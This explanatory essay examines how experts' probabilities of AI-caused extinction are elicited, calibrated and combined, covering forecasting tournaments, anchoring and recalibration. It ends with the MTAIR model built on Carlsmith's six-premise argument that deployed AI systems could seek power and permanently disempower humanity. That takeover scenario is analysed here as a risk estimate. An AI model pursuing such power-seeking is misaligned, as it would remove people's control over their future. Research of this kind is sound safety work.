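The two groups also disagreed about what counts as good evidence. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. They were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see real systems display dangerous abilities.

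Even experts who rely on base rates, or how often similar events have happened in the past, must decide which events are similar, so the disagreement is not simply between theory and base rates. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that extinction from AI has no proper reference class, or set of comparable events, and that an analyst who picks one is relying on intuition. The slow pace of human history and the extinction of many large mammals are both precedents, and no data set determines which applies.

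Long arguments also magnify small differences. If a catastrophe requires six steps, and one analyst gives each step a 70% chance while another gives each 40%, their final estimates are 12% and 0.4%. The blogger titotal recalls in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that in 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at 2%, by giving him a 50% chance of surviving each of a series of stages. Titotal thinks Silver's most likely mistake was ignoring the correlation between stages, since a candidate who survives one is more likely to survive the next. Breaking a risk into steps can therefore make it look too small as well as too large.

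The evidence for this cause comes mainly from what 22 people wrote and said during the project. One reader of the institute's summary suggested that the preference for theory could be a result of the disagreement, because someone who predicts a break with the past has to argue for it, while someone who expects continuity can point to the record. The institute would like to find out whether the same people differ in this way in other debates, since that would help settle the question.

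### Answering habits

Experts also have to translate a vague sense of danger into a number, and the format of the question can greatly affect that number. Titotal quotes an experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute with members of the public. When 912 college graduates gave percentages, their median was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, respondents from the same sample saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before answering in the form "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for human extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

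Titotal attributes the drop to anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to a number they have just seen. The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which mattered more. Experts may have firmer opinions than the public, but they are probably not immune to anchoring. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%, and the AI experts' median was 3%. Anchoring could explain this, or the experts may have found the earlier estimates reasonable.

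However, anchoring is a better explanation for differences between surveys than for disagreement within one. An anchor that everyone in a survey sees pulls their estimates toward the same value, so it doesn't explain why they disagree and may well make them look more united than they are.

Rounding adds to the spread in experts' estimates. Someone who thinks the risk is about 0.3% might write 0, 0.1% or 1%. In log-odds, the step from 0.3% to 1% is as large as the step from 50% to 77%, so a careless choice between small numbers can look like a serious disagreement.

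Titotal also proposes a "humility bias". A person who knows nothing about supervolcanoes might feel overconfident putting the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years below 5%, when the scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. This would help explain why so many people put unfamiliar risks at a few per cent, but it is a conjecture, and titotal does not measure it. Some forecasters may also not be trying very hard. On Metaculus, they have no incentive to do well on questions about extinction, and *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk Forecast?* mentions people who joked about betting low on them.

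### Who counts as an expert

Researchers surveying experts on existential risk first have to decide who counts as one. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* quotes Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, who concluded that no existing field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risks of advanced AI. Machine-learning researchers know how the systems work, but the risk also depends on politics, weapons and how societies respond to danger.

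Superforecasters have a different kind of qualification, which most of them earned by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, according to Murphy and colleagues. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that most of the evidence on this sort of forecasting concerns geopolitical events no more than two years ahead.

The makeup of the sample can change a survey's result even when nobody's opinion changes. Suppose that 60% of a field put the risk at 1%, 30% put it at 10%, and 10% put it at 60%. The average estimate is 9.6%. If the most worried tenth are three times as likely as the others to answer a survey, the survey average will be 18%.

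It is hard to say how large this effect is in practice. Most of the safety researchers in Field's sample came from the fellowship programme that supported the survey, and people with ties to effective altruism were far more common among the tournament's experts than among its superforecasters. But correcting for such imbalances barely changed LEAP's results. Professional background also made little difference in LEAP. Of 408 comparisons between groups such as economists and computer scientists, 32 were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 20. However, those early LEAP questions were about the progress and uses of AI, and recruitment may matter more for questions about extinction.

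### Preparing estimates for a fitted curve

An analyst should correct for differences of definition before fitting a curve to experts' estimates. Suppose that, of the three experts at 1%, 10% and 60%, the third meant the risk if someone builds superintelligent AI this century. If that expert puts the chance of someone building it at 25% and sees no risk otherwise, their estimate of the overall risk, which is what the other two gave, is 15%. The average of the three then falls from 23.7% to 8.7%, and disagreement's share of the variance falls from 37% to 4%. An analyst who fitted a curve to the original numbers would have mistaken a difference in wording for a deep division among experts.

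Surveying more experts gives a better picture of the spread in their answers but doesn't narrow it, because each new answer has its own noise. Researchers can reduce this noise by asking each expert several times, in different formats and on different days, and averaging that person's answers in log-odds. If a third of the variance between answers were noise of this kind, averaging four independent answers per person would reduce the total variance by a quarter. Averaging won't remove an anchor that affects all of a person's answers.

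Differences of worldview remain after all this, and representing them may require a curve with more than one peak. For example, two camps of equal size might be centred on the collaboration's final medians of 0.12% and 20%, each with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds. A single logit-normal distribution (one whose log-odds follow a bell-shaped curve) fitted to the whole group would be centred at about 1.7%. It would put 32% of the experts between 0.5% and 5%, although only 7% of them are in that range.

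It is less certain whether real experts form two camps. The collaboration has a gap in the middle because its organisers recruited people from either side. Field's correlations would fit two camps or a continuum, and most of the AI experts in the tournament were spread fairly evenly across their range. An analyst should therefore plot the log-odds before choosing a curve, and use one with two peaks only if both peaks appear in a sample not selected for its opinions. With only a handful of experts, the plot may not settle the question.

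## Are the experts calibrated, and does their spread show how wrong they may be?

MTAIR gives two reasons for adding a second layer: experts disagree widely, and their estimates are poorly calibrated. Comparing the estimates is enough to check for disagreement, but checking calibration requires a record of forecasts and outcomes, like this invented one for a forecaster who answered 500 yes-or-no questions.

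| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| 20% | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 80% | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| 95% | 100 | 85 | 85% |

For a calibrated forecaster, the first and last columns would match apart from chance. This forecaster is overconfident, since events given a 5% chance happened three times as often as stated, and events given a 95% chance failed to happen three times as often as stated. Calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. Someone who answered 50% to all 500 questions would be perfectly calibrated, because exactly half of the events happened, but their answers would not distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

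Nobody can draw up such a table for existential catastrophe, because there are no past cases and the first may leave no one to record it. Small probabilities are hard to check even for events that recur. To tell whether events forecast at 0.1% happen 0.1% of the time and not 0.5%, a researcher would need about a thousand such forecasts, and would then be comparing one expected event with five.

Waiting to see who is right doesn't help much either. If the three experts who put the risk at 1%, 10% and 60% each assume a constant annual risk until 2100, the 60% expert would give an 88% chance of getting through the next ten years, and the 1% expert would give 99.9%. Ten safe years would therefore shift the odds toward the 1% expert over the 60% expert by a factor of only 1.13.

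*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a field where feedback on accuracy is slow and proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Researchers usually check instead how well the same people do on questions that resolve sooner.

### Near-term questions from the tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts on these questions and found that superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

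However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Both rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly.

Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three tests of AI models and to gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025.

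| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These averages look worse than they are, because when a question has many possible answers, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a low probability to the one that turns out to be right. If a test score were equally likely to fall in any of ten ranges, such a forecaster would always give the correct range 10%. The better evidence of error is that all four results were surprises in the same direction.

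Forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so they are not always too cautious about technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The superforecasters were closer on both questions, whereas the experts had been closer on AI.

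The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy scores and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The organisers had hoped these scores would show whose long-run estimates to trust. But a score from 38 questions reflects a good deal of luck, which pulls any correlation towards zero and could have hidden a real link. For now, an analyst can't use the tournament record to choose between the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI and the AI experts' 3%. The next group of questions resolves in 2030.

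Underestimating AI progress still affects the risk estimates somewhat. In LEAP's ninth round, the median chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If we ignore the scenarios in between, an expert who holds both figures and sees a 20% chance of rapid progress would put the overall risk at 3.6%. Raising that chance to 60% would raise the risk to 6.8%. So correcting even a big mistake about the speed of AI would less than double this expert's estimate, though the 2% and 10% figures remain untested.

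### A forecast about the Millennium Prize Problems

In 2025, Murphy and colleagues asked the LEAP panel whether AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven mathematics problems, only one of which had been solved at the time. The median expert gave about 10% by the end of 2027, about 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The experts disagreed widely about 2040, with a quarter giving less than 30% and another quarter giving more than 81%.

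AI reached this milestone twice in 2026. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, produced by an internal system, that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. In a statement quoted in Yates (2026), *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, Alpöge credits the discovery to work with Anthropic's model Claude. Both proofs exist in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

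LEAP's question may not have resolved, because it requires more than a proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute must credibly report a solution by an AI, or by people who testify to substantial AI assistance. Assistance counts as substantial only if most of a panel of five mathematicians agree that the AI-assisted part is original and important and probably could not have been produced without the AI. Without a credible report, the answer is "No".

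Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, calls the Riemann announcement one of "enormous historic significance" but defends the "unhurried nature" of its evaluation. A "Yes" by the end of 2027 is possible because the question requires only a reported solution, not the award of the prize. But if the evaluation is slow, the formal answer for 2027 could be "No" more than a year after the proofs appeared, and the experts' scores would then partly reflect how quickly a committee worked.

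Metaculus' question *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* requires an AI to work on its own and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. A proof that a mathematician found with an AI might therefore satisfy LEAP's terms but not Metaculus'. The ten Metaculus forecasters had a median date of January 2037.

If the event counts, it is evidence that the experts' 10% forecasts are too low, but not proof, since one in ten of a calibrated forecaster's 10% events happen. Suppose one hypothesis holds that events to which these experts give 10% happen 10% of the time, and a rival holds that they happen 40% of the time. The event is four times as likely under the rival, so a person who found the two equally plausible beforehand should now give the rival 80%.

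The size of the panel doesn't strengthen this evidence, because all 339 forecasts are about the same event. The Olympiad medal, the Navier–Stokes proof and the Riemann proof aren't independent tests either, since anyone who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics would probably get all three wrong. The example may also have been picked because it is striking, so a fairer check would look at everything the forecasters predicted.

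Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares several sets of forecasts with 18 months of outcomes. Most of the forecasts underestimated the pace of progress. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd, a LEAP panellist who was more bullish than most, had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027 at 7%. But most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

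Forecasts covering only 2025 were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where the actual result was 40.7%. On a test of simple computer tasks, the median forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The one big miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* similarly describes the combined forecasts for 2025 as about right on benchmarks, but too low on revenue and too high on public attention to AI.

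Forecasters may have assumed a rate of progress between the older trend and the faster one since 2024, which would fit both sets of results. Todd recalls often forecasting halfway between the two in early 2025, because it was unclear whether the faster progress would last. This assumption causes little error over a few months, but the error grows with the length of the forecast, which would be a bad sign for estimates that run to 2100.

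### Disagreement and error

These records give some support to the view that experts are poorly calibrated about AI. However, the spread of their opinions is a poor measure of how wrong they may be, because it can understate or overstate their error.

If it rains on 30 of 100 days, a forecaster who knows only the local climate and says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated. So is a colleague with a radar image who says 10% on 60 days, six of them rainy, and 60% on the other 40, 24 of them rainy. The two still disagree by 20 or 30 percentage points every day because they have different information. Two other forecasters who rely on the same faulty instrument and always say 10% never disagree, but their forecasts are 20 points too low on average.

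Simple algebra shows what the spread can and cannot reveal. Let r be the right probability, in the sense of the one that a competent judge would reach after a thorough review of the evidence, and let m be the average of the experts' probabilities p. Whatever r is:

average of (p − r)² = (m − r)² + variance of p

The variance of the three experts' estimates is 0.067. If r is 10%, their average squared error is 0.086, of which 0.019 is the squared error of the group's average. If r is 80%, their average squared error is 0.385, of which 0.317 is the squared error of the group's average. The spread is the same in both cases, although the group's average is badly wrong only in the second.

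The spread does set a minimum for the experts' typical error (the square root of the average squared error). If three people say 1%, 10% and 60%, their typical error is at least 26 points, whatever the right answer is. By the same formula, averaging their estimates removes the part of the error that comes from disagreement, but not any error that everyone shares. Medians showed a similar gain in the tournament, where they were about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters.

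For example, the median expert in LEAP expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and only 23% of the experts had a central forecast of 90% or more. According to Todd, AI reached 94% in September 2026. The panel had disagreed a good deal, but the result still exceeded what about three-quarters of its members expected for 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% by 2030 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. Todd puts the actual score at 53% by the end of 2025.

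A forecaster's sense of difficulty may be no better a guide. The superforecaster in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* says the Millennium question "didn't feel harder to forecast", and that only people's accuracy can show how hard it was.

Some disagreements are also harder to explain by differences in information. The sceptics and the concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration spent eight weeks exchanging arguments and still ended at medians of 0.12% and 20%. By then they shared much of their evidence, so at least one side was probably weighing it badly. Their disagreement doesn't show which side that was, or whether the right answer lies between the two medians.

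Researchers could test whether spread predicts error by using LEAP, which asks the same panel many questions. Once enough of these resolve, they could check whether the average forecast was further off on the questions where the experts disagreed more. If it was, spread would be a useful warning sign for similar questions. Applying the result to extinction would still be speculative, because the errors that matter there may not show up in any near-term question.

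### Recalibration

If experts are miscalibrated, the direct remedy is to correct their probabilities. A common correction works in log-odds:

logit(p′) = a + b · logit(p)

Here p is the stated probability and p′ the corrected one. If b is below 1, it shrinks the distance from 50%, which corrects overconfidence. If b is above 1, it stretches that distance, which corrects underconfidence. Changing a moves every estimate up or down by the same amount in log-odds, which helps if a forecaster consistently underestimates a type of event. When a = 0 and b = 1, p′ equals p.

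For the forecaster with 500 answers, a = 0 and b = 0.6 fit well. A stated 5% has log-odds of −2.94. Multiplying by 0.6 gives −1.77, or 15%. The table shows the three experts' estimates after this correction and, separately, after one with a = 0.69 and b = 1, which doubles the odds.

| Stated | Corrected for overconfidence (a = 0, b = 0.6) | Odds doubled (a = 0.69, b = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 2% |
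| 10% | 21% | 18% |
| 60% | 56% | 75% |
| Average: 23.7% | 27.7% | 31.7% |

Correcting for overconfidence brings the experts' estimates closer together. The distance between the lowest and the highest falls from 5.0 to 3.0 in log-odds, and disagreement's share of the variance falls from 37% to 22%. This weakens the argument that poor calibration calls for a second layer of uncertainty based on the spread of opinion, because if the experts are overconfident in this way, their raw spread overstates how much they would disagree after correction. Doubling every expert's odds, by contrast, would not change the distances in log-odds.

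Poor calibration can also justify a second layer of uncertainty, from doubt about how much to correct an expert's estimate. Suppose an analyst corrects an estimate by multiplying its log-odds by b, and finds values of 0.6, 0.8 and 1 for b equally plausible. A single expert's 10% then becomes 21%, 15% or 10%, each with a weight of one third. The analyst now has a second-order distribution from one expert, without any disagreement between experts, and its width depends on how good that expert's track record is.

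For very small probabilities, the correction depends heavily on b. An estimate of one in a million becomes about one in 4,000 if b is 0.6, and about one in 63,000 if b is 0.8. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction from AI would become 3.4% with b = 0.6, more than the AI experts' uncorrected 3%. An analyst who fitted b to forecasts between 5% and 95% has no evidence that the same value holds for probabilities this small, so a record of everyday forecasts is not enough support for a correction that changes the result this much.

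An analyst can't estimate a or b from the four AI outcomes in the tournament, because they include only events that happened. The estimate requires all the forecasts, including those of events that did not occur. Forecasters also erred in opposite directions on AI and climate technology, so a single value of a for both might be near zero and wrong for each. Forecasts about AI, sorted by time horizon, would be the most relevant data.

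Another way to check experts' calibration is to test them on questions from their own field whose answers the analyst already knows. The risk analyst Roger Cooke built an elicitation method on this idea. Each expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile for a series of quantities, and a calibrated expert's ranges should contain the true value nine times in ten. Across the many studies in Cooke's database, experts' ranges are commonly too narrow, and some experts do much better than others. This is good evidence that knowing a subject does not by itself make someone calibrated. But the studies cover measurable quantities, and an expert who gives sensible ranges for those might still be very bad at judging the chance of something that has never happened.

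### Allowing for a flawed argument

A track record measures the forecaster. One can also ask how reliable the argument behind a particular estimate is. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really the risk on condition that the calculation is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, the overall probability is:

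P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Their example is a report that puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, which makes the overall risk about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, a mistake in the report would be a much more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

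A flaw rate of one in a thousand is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11% of statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying.

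Their main example is the safety of particle colliders. A 1999 analysis, which took around 30 steps, put the chance that an American collider would turn the Earth into "strange matter" below two in a billion per year of operation. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

The argument did turn out to have a gap. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had never destroyed the Earth, but observers could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected figure, less than one in a trillion per year, was lower than the original. A flaw in an argument makes its conclusion less reliable but does not by itself increase the danger.

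For moderate probabilities, a small chance of error hardly matters, which Ord and colleagues illustrate with the difference between 10% and 10.001%. Arguments about AI are much less secure than physics calculations, so a larger allowance for error seems reasonable. Suppose each of the three experts' arguments has a 20% chance of being flawed, and that the risk would be 10% if it is. The 1% estimate rises to 2.8%, the 10% estimate stays the same, and the 60% estimate falls to 50%. No estimate could end up below 2%, because the possibility of a flawed argument alone contributes 20% of 10%. An estimate of one in a billion would also rise to about 2%, and the details of that expert's reasoning would have almost no effect on the result.

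An analyst should not apply the formula to every number an expert gives. A published calculation can't fully account for errors in the calculation itself, but an expert who says "10%" may already have considered the chance of being wrong. If so, applying the formula would count the same doubt twice. Researchers can avoid this by asking separately how likely the catastrophe is if the expert's main argument holds, how likely it is if the argument fails, and how confident the expert is in the argument.

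Evidence can narrow down P(not A). Ord and colleagues divide it into the chances that the background theory is inadequate, that the model built on it is inadequate, and that the calculations contain an error. Each part has its own history of failures. They recommend that other people repeat the calculations and that a "red team" try to show that the danger is real. A second, independent argument for the same conclusion helps even more. If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of failing, both fail only 1% of the time. That figure would not apply to two arguments that rest on the same assumption about AI.

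P(X|not A), the risk someone should assign with the main argument set aside, is harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues concede that very little is known about what value to give it, even for colliders. For the expert who estimates 1%, again assuming a 20% chance of a flaw, the overall risk is 1% if this fallback is also 1%, 2.8% if it is 10%, and 10.8% if it is 50%. On AI, the sceptics and the concerned participants already disagreed about something close to this fallback when they started from different precedents.

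## How did the MTAIR model turn reviewers' estimates into a distribution?

The MTAIR model starts from the argument in Carlsmith (2021), *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for Open Philanthropy that splits the path to catastrophe into six premises and gives each a probability. The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from having power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. An existential catastrophe here is an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to human civilisation.

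All the premises concern the period up to 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would seek power in unintended ways, but look attractive to deploy, are much easier to build than systems that would not | 40% | 21% |
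| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40% figures lower the product most. On the third premise, Carlsmith expected a perfectly safe system to be very hard to build, but thought that training against visible power-seeking might work well enough in practice. On the fifth, $1 trillion is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. A disaster of that size is far less severe than losing control of the world, and it would give people strong reasons to respond.

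In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10% without publishing new figures for the premises. Even if the first premise were certain, the product of the other five original figures would be only 7.9%, so the change probably reflects more than an expectation of faster AI progress.

Carlsmith also warned that this method can make the estimate too low. People may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each added premise tends to lower the product. A catastrophe could also happen without all six premises holding. As a check, Carlsmith restated the argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak check, because Carlsmith was by then used to thinking in terms of the original six.

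### The reviewers

Open Philanthropy asked other people to review the report and give their own probabilities. The questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, acknowledged that it defined some claims imprecisely and asked for only a loose sense of each reviewer's view. Carlsmith posted the answers of twelve reviewers in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) and later updates. Nine of the twelve answered all six questions. The last column of the table is the product of each person's answers, and the last row is the median of each column.

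| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9.0% |
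| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11.4% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30.0% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 43.5% |
| Median | 65% | 80% | 65% | 63% | 50% | 90% | 3.5% |

The other three reviewers did not give a separate probability for each of the six premises. Nate Soares merged several premises and gave an overall risk of more than 77%. David Wallace left out the sixth premise and put the overall risk at 2%. An anonymous computer scientist skipped the third, answered several others only with limits such as "much less than 1%", and put the overall risk below 0.001%. Kokotajlo answered all six questions, but his overall estimate was 65%, well above the 43.5% product of his answers, partly because he was concerned that multiplying many steps makes a risk look too small.

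The reviewers were not a random sample of experts. Open Philanthropy approached some of them because they had well-developed views that differed from Carlsmith's in either direction, and it included few mainstream machine-learning researchers. The estimates would probably have been closer together if Open Philanthropy had not sought reviewers who disagreed.

### Fitting a curve to one question

The MTAIR project first mapped arguments about AI risk as diagrams, with boxes for claims and arrows showing how one claim influences another. According to Analytica's *Could humans lose control over advanced AI?*, seven researchers carried out this phase, and a second phase aimed to add numbers. The model in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* is part of the second phase. It runs in Analytica, a modelling program made by the company where Lonnie Chrisman, one of the paper's three co-authors,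 is chief technology officer.

For each of the six questions, Martin and colleagues treat the reviewers' answers as a sample from a wider range of expert opinion and fit a logit-normal distribution to them. Suppose the three experts' 1%, 10% and 60% are answers to one of the questions.

The first step is to convert the answers to log-odds, which are −4.60, −2.20 and 0.41. Their mean is −2.13. Their distances from the mean are 2.47, 0.07 and 2.53, and the squares of these distances add up to 12.5. Dividing by two, one less than the number of experts, gives a variance of 6.25, so the standard deviation is 2.50.

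The next step is to draw a bell curve with this mean and standard deviation and convert it back to probabilities. The middle of the curve, −2.13, becomes a median of 10.6%. On a bell curve, a tenth of the values lie more than 1.28 standard deviations below the middle, and another tenth lie more than 1.28 above it. Here those points are −5.33 and 1.08, which convert to about 0.5% and 75%. The mean of the fitted distribution is about 24%, close to the experts' plain average of 23.7%.

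MTAIR's procedure takes the spread from the log-odds in the same way, but centres the curve on the median answer. For the three experts, the centre is then 10% instead of 10.6%, which makes little difference. Because the centre and spread are set separately, a user can put the reviewers' spread around a single person's estimate, such as Carlsmith's.

A fitted curve covers opinions that nobody in the sample expressed. The one for the three experts implies that about 16% of experts would put the risk above 60%, including 4% who would put it above 90%, and that another 16% would put it below 1%. That is reasonable if the three are a small sample from a large and varied group, but the width of the curve is then very uncertain, and a single fitted curve leaves out that uncertainty. If the log-odds in the wider group do follow a bell curve, a 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation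 runs from 1.3 to almost 16. With nine answers the interval is much narrower, from about 0.7 to 1.9 times the estimate, but still wide enough to change the result.

One unusual answer can also determine most of the curve's width. On the third question, the log-odds of the nine reviewers with complete answers have a standard deviation of 2.6, which falls to 1.0 without Thorstad's 0.1%. For a curve centred on 65%, the middle 80% runs from 6% to 98% with Thorstad's answer and from 33% to 88% without it. Because a bell curve is symmetrical, this optimistic answer stretches it upwards as well as downwards, which makes near-certain pessimism on this question look more common. That is a lot of influence for one answer when the questionnaire had asked only for rough numbers.

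### From six curves to one

Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation draws one value from each of the six curves and multiplies them. The product is the overall risk according to one imaginary expert. After many repetitions, the products form the second-order distribution. Martin and colleagues show it as an exceedance plot, in which the curve's height at each level of risk is the share of products greater than that level.

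They report three sets of results:

| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Reviewers' estimates without a fitted spread | Median of 9.15% |
| First plot, with the reviewers' spread | 10% of experts above 17%, and 5% above 27% |
| Second plot, with the reviewers' spread | 50% of experts below 1%, and 10% above 15% |

Apart from the small difference between 17% and 15%, the two plots are compatible, because a distribution can have half its values below 1% and a long tail that reaches past 27%. The larger discrepancy is in the median, which is 9.15% in one place and under 1% in another.

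The first figure, 9.15%, is probably a product of medians from a slightly different set of answers than those in the table. Multiplying the table's six medians gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.65 × 0.63 × 0.50 × 0.90 = 9.6%. The figure is almost certainly not the median of the reviewers' overall estimates, which would be 3.5% for the nine products in the table, or about 2.8% for the overall figures that all twelve reviewers gave. A product of medians is the risk according to a composite reviewer who gives the middle answer to every question, which no actual reviewer did.

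The composite reviewer's 9.6%, the real reviewers' 3.5% and the simulation's "less than 1%" differ mainly because of how strongly the six answers are correlated across people. If the reviewers had ranked in the same order on every question, the middle reviewer would have given the median answer every time, and the median product would have been 9.6%. The simulation instead draws each answer independently, so an imaginary expert can combine Kokotajlo's view of how soon APS systems will arrive with Thorstad's view of how hard they are to make safe. Most of these imaginary experts have at least one answer low enough to make the whole product small, and the median falls further as the curves get wider.

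The real reviewers were in between. Lifland and Kokotajlo gave high answers throughout, while the anonymous engineer gave 90% on two questions and 10% on another.

Independent draws affect the mean too. Martin and colleagues give the rule for two quantities x and y, where E stands for the mean and cov for the covariance, which is positive when x and y tend to be high together:

E[xy] = E[x] E[y] + cov(x, y)

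They accept that the covariances between experts' answers are probably not zero, but their model doesn't estimate them. The mean of the nine products in the table is 11.2%. If a computer instead picked a reviewer at random for each of the six answers, the mean would be the product of the six average answers, or 5.6%. Ignoring the links between answers therefore halves the average risk in this group. However, Lifland and Kokotajlo account for almost three-quarters of the 11.2%, so the effect could be quite different in another group.

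Carlsmith had noticed the same problem. A footnote to the 2022 version of *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* describes a test in which low-end values for the premises gave a risk of about 0.1% and high-end values gave about 40%. Drawing values at random narrowed this range somewhat but missed some of the correlations.

The simulated distribution consequently doesn't match the reviewers' estimates very well. It puts half of experts below 1% and a tenth above 15%, whereas a third of the twelve reviewers gave an overall risk below 1% and a quarter gave one above 15%. Twelve reviewers are too few to establish the true shares among experts in general, but the differences are in the direction one would expect if the simulation had separated answers that belong together.

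### The choice of reviewers

A different group of reviewers would have moved the centre of the distribution as well as its width. The company Good Judgment later put the six questions to superforecasters, and Carlsmith reports the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The superforecasters' medians in May 2023 were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. They gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did, and the rest much lower ones.

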